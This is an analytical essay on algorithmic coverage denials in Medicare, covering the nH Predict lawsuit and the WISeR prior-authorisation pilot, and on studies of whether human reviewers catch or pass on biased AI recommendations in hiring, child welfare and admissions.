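Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another family sued in federal court in Minnesota, blaming the AI tool nH Predict for the loss of coverage. They want to represent everyone in the same position. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reported their central allegations that the company knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate and counted on very few patients appealing. A naviHealth spokesman replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions and that the case has no merit.

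In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because the federal Medicare statute overrides them, but he allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians make coverage decisions. The court has to determine whether the company kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. A win for the families would therefore show that UnitedHealth used the wrong decision-maker, but not how many of the decisions were medically wrong.

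The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The company must also disclose the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluates its care coordinators, and who sits on its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth had argued that the board's work was irrelevant. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The order expressly defers the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

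The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding cannot isolate the tool's effect because naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month. The cause could be new staff, new policies, the software or all three.

Under *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the parties will argue into the spring of 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, about four years after the families sued.

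Humana, which also used naviHealth, is defending a class action similar to UnitedHealth's. Cigna faces a lawsuit over its PxDx system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. CBS News cites a ProPublica review that found Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. At the alleged speed, that would have taken about 83 hours of doctors' time. If the allegation is true, Cigna had a physician involved in every denial, as UnitedHealth says it does, but this did almost nothing for patients.

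### What the 90 percent figure can and cannot show

The families base their 90 percent error rate on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At that appeal rate, the reversals are very weak evidence of how often the denials overall were wrong.

Take 100,000 denials. At those rates, patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. The other 99,800 denials go unexamined. If every one of those was correct, 180 denials were wrong, and if every one was mistaken, 99,980 were. The true error rate could lie anywhere between 0.18 and 99.98 percent. In general, if a share *a* of patients appeal and a share *r* of them win, the share of wrong denials lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). (This treats the result of every appeal as correct.)

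More appeals narrow the range only slightly. The table applies the calculation to two better-documented sets of rates. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) gives the rates for Medicare Advantage as a whole, where "reversed" includes partial reversals. The last row uses federal inspectors' findings.

| Per 100,000 denials | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed | Possible number wrong |
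|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint | 200 | 180 | 99,800 | 180 to 99,980 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11,700 | 9,559 | 88,300 | 9,559 to 97,859 |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18,000 | 17,100 | 82,000 | 17,100 to 99,100 |

Some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or confused, and they may have needed the care most. Others may have had weaker cases, such as those whose doctors privately agreed with the insurer. If most people who didn't appeal had weaker cases, the true number would be well below the top of each range.

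An insurer could estimate the error rate among all its unappealed denials to within about five percentage points by having independent physicians re-examine 400 of them chosen at random. This would cost very little compared with four years of litigation.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, covers 19 insurers. They refused 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility and reversed 95 percent of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. Even if all the unappealed denials were correct, the insurers had wrongly refused about one request in fifty. They refused 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent of those from everyone else.

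naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It refused 14 percent of them, and the insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal. Commentators often cite this as evidence against nH Predict, but the inspectors were counting requests for admission, while the Lokken case concerns stays that ended too early. UnitedHealth also says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' data.

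Other evidence also suggests that the trouble goes beyond the tool, since people evidently made many bad denials without it. Becker's, in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, reports that naviHealth refused 73 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. *OIG* (2018), a summary by the American Hospital Association, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75 percent of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016, years before UnitedHealth adopted the tool.

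A high reversal rate does not always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because an appeal may include records missing from the original request. The rate also varies with the type of care. Insurers reversed only 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term hospitals, according to HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The insurers' trade group AHIP complained, according to Connole, that the inspectors had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. Such variations are a reason to have reviews, but they don't explain why insurers reverse nearly all their nursing-facility denials on appeal.

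### WISeR brings AI reviews to traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in the history of traditional Medicare. CMS hired one technology company for each of six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

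The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. CMS later postponed two of them, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Emergency care is exempt. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that prior authorisation is formally optional. A doctor can ask the company for approval first, or treat the patient and let the company examine the claim before Medicare pays, but a doctor who treats first risks not being paid.

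The companies use AI to compare medical records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software may approve a request by itself, but only an appropriately licensed clinician may recommend against payment. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, says that its system immediately approves 88 percent of the requests where the clinical data support approval. This division of labour seems sensible, since a mistaken approval by the software costs money but never leaves a patient untreated. It also resembles the Dutch arrangement, in which the computer passed low-risk files and officials saw only the suspicious ones.

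CMS has a serious reason to look for waste. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), as relayed by Financial Express, puts national spending on the pilot's services at $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes. The average cost per use of skin substitutes had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. The inspector general has raised major concerns about fraud.

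The same figures weaken the case for including so many services in the pilot. All the services other than skin substitutes cost about $2 billion nationally, yet the patients who have complained publicly were mostly waiting for pain treatment. A pilot limited to skin substitutes would have covered 83 percent of the spending without affecting patients who needed pain treatment.

### Paying companies out of the savings

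CMS pays its ordinary claims contractors based on what a review costs them, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) quotes GAO's description of this as calculated from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* gives the maximum share as 20 percent, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* gives it as 25 percent. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

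As safeguards, CMS pays a company nothing for a denial that the patient overturns on appeal, and reduces the company's payment if it scores badly on speed and accuracy. Records that EFF (2026) obtained show that this reduction is only 5 to 10 percent.

An example shows how weak these are. Suppose that a procedure costs $2,000 and the company's share is 20 percent. Approval earns it nothing and denial earns it $400. If 12 percent of wrongly refused patients appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, and all of them win, the company still earns an average of $352 for each wrongful denial. The largest quality penalty would reduce that to about $317. (The example leaves out patients whose doctors resubmit the request successfully, and the risk that CMS will drop a company that behaves badly.)

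Friese says that the companies have strong incentives to get decisions right, and they do have reputations and future contracts to protect. But the payment formula doesn't reward a clinician for noticing that a patient needs the treatment, and the doctor seeking approval gains financially from giving it. A reviewer on a fixed fee would have no financial interest in either decision.

### Fewer procedures, for unknown reasons

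In October 2026, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett on the pilot's first six months. They used a difference-in-differences design, which removes nationwide trends by subtracting the change in a service elsewhere from its change in the pilot states over the same period. According to HealthDay (2026), the data covered more than 310 million patient records and compared the pilot states with every other state and the District of Columbia.

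Relative to the other states, visits fell from their earlier level by 15.0 percent for epidural steroid injections and by 19.5 percent for the other targeted services. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services outside the pilot, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the drop.

Neprash cautioned that they cannot yet tell whether the care patients missed "was wasteful or necessary". A fall of this size could mean that the companies were stopping useless injections or that doctors had given up on the paperwork. Some of the missing procedures may only have been delayed. An injection postponed from February to July would count as a reduction.

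The effect may also have little to do with AI. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request in Ohio until its unfinished software was ready. If the number of procedures in Ohio fell during that time, the burden of applying would be a likelier cause than a decision by a human or AI reviewer. To settle the question, researchers would need to track whether the patients who went without procedures got worse.

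Individual cases suggest that some refusals were wrong. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes a radiologist in Tulsa who recorded four times that his patient had no numbness and then received a denial that cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested approval to treat a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI invented these details. Friese says he hasn't heard of such errors, and nobody outside the companies can check, because little information about the software is public. A tired clinician could have made either mistake, but in both cases the clinician who was supposed to catch such errors did not.

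### The argument from contestability

Defenders of these systems can respond to concerns about mistakes by pointing out that patients can appeal. According to the argument from contestability, the need for appeals is a reason to keep people in charge. Nobody can write coverage rules that fit every patient, so some refusals will be wrong. A wrong refusal is tolerable if the patient can learn the reason, respond to it, and appeal to someone who can change the decision. A person has to hear that appeal, because a computer that applied the same rules to the same records would reach the same decision.

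The reversal rates partly support this. Patients who appealed after being refused a place in a nursing facility nearly always won, so hearing appeals made a difference, and abolishing them would plainly do harm.

However, the right to appeal protects only people who can use it. An 85-year-old who has just left hospital may not understand the denial letter, and may have no relative who does. Even among denials of nursing-facility admission, 82 percent went unchallenged. The complaint in the Lokken case alleges that UnitedHealth relied on the low appeal rate. If so, that rate made wrongful denials profitable, and the right to appeal failed to discipline the insurer as intended.

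Appeals also take time, which some patients don't have. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu (2026) describes Richard Badalamente, who is 88 and cares for his wife. His doctor asked Virtix to approve a spinal injection in early February. Virtix refused, then approved it after an appeal, and he had the injection in late April. Meanwhile, he went from one cane to two and then to a walker. Virtix says that it decides within a few days, and that delays can arise when doctors leave out documents or are slow to appeal. Another patient, Keith Magnuson, gave up on the process and paid for his own injection. The Lokken family could also afford to continue care, but patients without savings can only appeal.

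Doctors can help by appealing on their patients' behalf, since they know the medicine and the forms, but the extra work is unpaid and leaves them less time to treat other patients. DistilINFO reports that the judge in the Lokken case excused the families from completing UnitedHealth's appeals before suing because the process was effectively futile. Even when an insurer reverses nearly every denial that reaches the end of its appeals process, most people may be unable to use that process.

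The argument is a good reason to let patients appeal to a person, but it does not excuse a careless first decision. It would be stronger if coverage continued until the appeal was over, or if a second clinician automatically checked every refusal to a patient too ill to appeal. Both safeguards would cost money and let some unnecessary care through. That seems justified for nursing-facility admissions, where 95 percent of appealed refusals are overturned, but it may not be for a $21,200 skin substitute from a supplier under suspicion.

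### Who has been watching

Patients complained within weeks of WISeR's launch, and CMS responded. Hanson reports that between January and March 2026 it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denial. It also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline for decisions. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) calls this an early test of whether the agency can oversee the companies it hired. The order concerned lateness, which is easy to measure, but a company could meet the deadline by denying requests faster.

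The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records in March. CMS had declined to publish the contracts, even when members of Congress asked. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September and more in October. The records include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, and figures showing that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. EFF says that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in that time, but Financial Express, also citing EFF, gives 5,944, so the total is uncertain.

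In its lawsuit, EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias, and it says little is known about how the algorithms work. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions. EFF doubts that a clinician's sign-off is enough of a safeguard, given the risk of automation bias. It thinks the safeguard depends on whether clinicians have time to evaluate a request and authority to overrule the software.

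In December 2025, four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine how the pilot began (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Federal agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and CMS had not sent its announcement of the pilot. Its parent department argued that the announcement was only guidance, but GAO disagreed in May 2026. CMS had insisted that the criteria for coverage were unchanged. GAO reasoned that a new procedure can change the outcome of a claim even when the criteria stay the same, and so affects the rights of patients and doctors.

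GAO could not stop the pilot, but its ruling allowed Congress to vote on repeal. Senate Republicans defeated repeal that summer in a party-line vote. In the House, the Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to bar any spending on WISeR, though the amendment is unlikely to survive into law, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. CMS still plans to expand the pilot. It intends to exempt doctors with good compliance records, which should reduce needless reviews. But a 2025 planning document also lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and an 83-day wait for one of those could be fatal.

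State legislatures have tried to ensure that a human makes coverage decisions. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes a growing body of state law on AI in these decisions, and Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a post on a vendor's blog, says that Washington, Texas and Arizona bar insurers from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. All three are WISeR states, but the laws may not help Medicare patients much, since federal law overrode several of the state claims in the Lokken case. The word "alone" creates the same loophole as "solely" in the GDPR, because an insurer could comply by having a physician approve refusals at the rate alleged against Cigna. A law that set a minimum review time for each refusal, or required the physician to record which facts in the file supported it, would make such cursory approval harder.

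## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations

Requiring a physician to record her reasons for a refusal helps only if a careful reviewer would notice the software's mistakes. The expectation that reviewers will catch errors is probably the most common reason for keeping a human in the loop. It is easier to test than most other reasons because, if it is correct, decisions will contain fewer errors with a reviewer than without one.

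### What European law expects of reviewers

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole created by the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender had turned someone down after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

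This makes reviewers' behaviour legally important. A decision still falls under Article 22 if the loan officer nearly always follows the score, but may fall outside it if the officer weighs the score against other evidence. The court did not specify how much reliance on the score brings a decision under Article 22.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most software for selecting job applicants. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. As Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, human oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

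*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed these duties in July 2026. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 in the areas listed in Annex III, including employment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

*Better Together*, a review of the Act's approach to fairness, finds that people expect human oversight to reduce bias and error, provide someone to hold accountable, and take individual circumstances into account. It concludes that the Act only partly puts these expectations into practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, sets a demanding standard for reducing bias and error. It calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

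### When a reviewer reduces errors

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. She removes h × e of the errors and adds f × (1 − e) new ones, so she reduces the total when

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and its reviewer corrects 30 percent of the wrong outputs but also overrides 3 percent of the correct ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 15 of the 50 errors and wrongly changes 28.5 of the 950 correct outputs, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 63.5. Errors increase because correct outputs are nineteen times as common as wrong ones, while she is only ten times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

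Rearranging the inequality gives e > f/(f + h), so this reviewer is useful only when the system is wrong more than about 9 percent of the time.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without the reviewer | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 24 | 164 |
| 85% | 850 | 255 | 4.5 | 599.5 |

The last row uses the failure rate of Michigan's computer-only fraud findings in the 2017 review. Almost any reviewer would have improved on a system that bad, though this reviewer would still have left about 600 false accusations. The first row shows that a reviewer who used to help can start doing harm if developers improve the system and nobody reconsiders the review process.

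Counting errors gives them all equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. Suppose the reviewer sees only decisions to stop someone's benefits, and a wrongful stop does 20 units of harm and a missed fraud does 4, as in the invented welfare example. At an error rate of 5 percent, she prevents 15 wrongful stops, which avoids 300 units of harm, and lets through 28.5 frauds, which adds 114. She increases the number of errors but reduces the total harm. This favours reviewers who can only reverse exclusions, like the clinicians in WISeR, over reviewers who can also exclude people the system would have accepted.

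The formula assumes that a case has only two possible outcomes, so overriding the wrong one produces the right one. When there are more than two, an official can catch an error without correcting it, for example by replacing one wrong payment with another.

### The European Commission's experiment

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory model's recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and in a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

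The researchers first recruited people to serve as applicants and measured their quality with two tasks. In February 2023, 274 Italians and 254 Germans spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which simulated doing a job. To simulate repaying a loan, they also received 100 units of experimental money, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and decided how much to pay back to the lender.

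The researchers then trained models to predict who had done well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to see a fair model's grades, and 477 to see a generic model's grades. Those who saw grades were free to ignore them, and everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

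#### What the professionals did

Without a model, the professionals slightly favoured women, picking a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 percent of the time. They picked an Italian over a similar German about 47 percent of the time, a difference from 50 percent that chance could explain.

Professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, but they hardly followed either. Even when a model's overall grades for two applicants differed the most, professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

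That small influence still affected who was discriminated against. The bias against men disappeared with a fair model but, according to the conference paper, became a bias against women with a generic one. According to the more cautious results section of the longer report, both kinds of model reduced the bias against men, and the generic one reversed it among male professionals.

The results for nationality were worse. The generic models made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the shift was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when deciding alone. The fair models ignored nationality, but German professionals who used them still preferred Germans, so a company could not eliminate this bias from its hiring just by removing nationality from its software.

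Asking the professionals about the models would not have revealed the problem. Despite the warning, those who used a generic model gave it the same fairness ratings as others gave a fair model. How much people said they relied on a model was also unrelated to how closely they followed its recommendations.

#### Why the overrides did not help

The human resources professionals would have made better hires, by the experiment's own measure, if they had followed the models more closely. The table gives the average number of sums completed by the applicants the professionals chose and by those the models recommended.

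| | No model | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the professionals | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the model | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than someone choosing at random, with or without a model. They therefore seem to have overridden good recommendations at about the same rate as bad ones. A reviewer who overrides both at the same rate reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

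The last row also shows that the discriminatory model was more accurate, so an employer that looked only at accuracy would prefer it. However, the comparison may overstate the accuracy of both models, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of applicants.

The most important limitation is that the researchers deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals also saw. Professionals who suspected a mistake had nothing further to check, whereas a real recruiter can telephone a former employer. The professionals therefore had little reason to override a grade unless they disagreed about what age or nationality predicts. The task was also artificial, and some participants found it unfamiliar. Professionals who later discussed the experiment thought it was relevant to their work but criticised the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the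 recommendations.

The experiment is good evidence that professional experience, freedom to override and a warning about bias are not enough to stop discrimination. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who can investigate a case themselves.

### Biased advice about equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study of résumé screening, found people much more willing to follow biased advice. The study recruited 528 Americans online. They were not selected for being recruiters, and most had little or no hiring experience.

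For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. Names and memberships in student and community groups indicated race. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications and served mainly to hide the purpose of the study. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group by two to one.

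Participants first chose without advice, then saw simulated AI recommendations with no racial bias, moderate bias and severe bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and reversed its direction for some participants. The table shows the results for eight well-paid occupations, such as construction manager and computer systems analyst.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
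|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices matched the advice almost exactly. They resisted severe bias slightly, but it still moved their choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. Wilson says in the University of Washington's announcement of the study, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), that unless the bias was obvious, people were "perfectly willing to accept" it. She also cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

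Recognising that the recommendations were poor did little to protect participants from their bias. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates, participants who called them poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs.

These participants behaved reasonably in one respect. The candidates were equally good, so following the advice did not lower the quality of their choices, and someone with four minutes and no strong preference may well use a recommendation to break the tie. The study shows that reviewers pass on bias in close cases, but not that they would choose an unqualified white candidate over a qualified Black one.

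Close cases are common in hiring, though, and a reviewer cannot recognise bias from a single one. If the software recommends two white men for a management job, they may simply be the best candidates. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer could miss the bias, because each choice is defensible on its own and the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations, which an ordinary reviewer never does.

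The researchers also tried a form of bias training by having some participants take an implicit association test before seeing the résumés instead of afterwards. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with words and pictures about status. Taking it first seemed to make participants up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is too weak to base a hiring policy on.

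### When reviewers have information of their own

The best evidence for human reviewers comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of these decisions by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They found that, in real cases, staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score they saw was an incorrect estimate of the risk. This was true even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The finding is consistent with the argument that human reviewers catch errors.

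The other study, by Cheng and colleagues, examined racial disparities in which children Allegheny County selected for investigation. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected would have been 20 percent if staff had followed the algorithm alone, but was 9 percent when they applied their own judgement. This counts against the idea that reviewers simply pass on a system's bias, though a smaller gap does not prove that decisions about individual children were better.

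Unlike the Commission's professionals, hotline staff have evidence that did not go into the score, because they hear about the family from the person who reported it. For example, a low-risk score looks wrong to someone who has just heard a teacher describe a child's bruises.

Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, covering 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 that estimated the applicant's chance of admission based on past decisions. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no applicant was rejected or advanced because of the score alone.

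It would have been unethical to deliberately show officers unfairly low scores for some applicants, so the researchers built two models of about equal accuracy. One was trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. The officer saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

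Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.4 percent got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

The result is only partly reassuring about automation bias. Given the margin of error, a true effect of about one percentage point is still plausible, and that would raise a 4 percent chance of admission by a quarter. The experiment also measures whether officers respond to a score, not whether they catch its errors. An officer who ignored every score, accurate or not, would produce the same result.

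Other field evidence is less favourable. Lee and colleagues report Albright's finding that Kentucky judges imposed harsher bail conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. They also cite Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If that is typical, h is lowest for the worst errors.

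Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, which are the tasks that human oversight laws address.

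This roughly fits the cases here. Reviewers did well on the hotline, where they had relevant evidence that the system lacked, and badly in the Commission's experiment, where they had none. Dane County's judges fit less neatly, because they made better decisions than the bail tool but did not improve when they saw its recommendations. Even an unaided human has a good chance of outperforming a tool that predicts poorly.

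### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a computer, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials should keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement, a word from Washington State's facial recognition law.

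Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them. Second, the policies therefore give lawmakers false assurance, and they permit algorithms they would otherwise reject because they believe a human will catch the mistakes. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable system by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame the same official when something goes wrong.

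On this account, an ineffective reviewer can be worse than none. Suppose that a city would refuse to buy a fraud model with a 40 percent error rate if the model decided cases alone, but buys it because caseworkers will check the results. If the caseworkers catch a quarter of the errors and overturn no correct decisions, 30 percent of decisions will still be wrong. The caseworkers have helped according to the formula, but they may have made things worse than if the city had not used the model, because it bought the model only on the expectation that they would check it.

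The child welfare studies suggest that Green's first claim is too sweeping, but his second does not depend on the first being true everywhere. Even if reviewers are effective in Allegheny County, lawmakers can be wrong to assume that they will be effective in another agency. Green observes that lawmakers rarely cite evidence either way.

He does not want governments to let computers decide alone, or to ban algorithms altogether. He proposes institutional oversight in two stages:

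1. The agency justifies in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a reviewer. The agency must also provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions.
2. The agency publishes the justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

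The first stage of Green's proposal sensibly shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show in advance that its reviewers catch errors. At present, a claimant has to show that a reviewer failed her, usually without seeing how the reviewer handled anyone else. Michigan could not have met Green's requirement for MiDAS's automatic findings, because nobody reviewed them. The Dutch tax authority would have had to explain how officials could check a score that came without reasons.

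Green's standard could be difficult for even a conscientious agency to meet. Amsterdam's analysis of bias was inconclusive even after a pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, and a small municipality could not afford such a pilot. A strict standard might also keep a poor manual process in place because no one had yet proved its replacement better. Green's approach seems justified despite these drawbacks for decisions such as stopping benefits, but excessive for software that only sorts the post.

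The second stage applies less widely, because Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters. It is unclear who would give democratic approval to a private employer's hiring software, although a rejected job applicant may suffer as much as a rejected claimant.

### Whether better conditions would make reviewers effective

Some researchers respond to findings like these by trying to improve the reviewer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion, for example, can reduce), and the intention to do the job properly.

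The requirements help explain the Commission's results. The professionals had complete power to choose differently, but they lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad grade. Their intentions were also doubtful. In interviews, thirteen of them described their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

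Time pressure also affects how people review. Faas and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and focus on those answers, or to make sure borderline students received fair grades. An employer could organize reviews this way, but it would have to know where its system tends to fail, and a biased recommendation may not look borderline.

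Gaube and colleagues would therefore divide the work. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear. Others study combined results over days or weeks, and can have the system retrained or redesigned. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. In Wilson's experiment, someone who saw only the totals would have noticed at once that the software favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs 74 percent of the time, although no individual reviewer could have known. This also narrows the disagreement between the two camps, because such monitoring is a form of institutional oversight.

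EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, similarly calls for rules on when to override a recommendation, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

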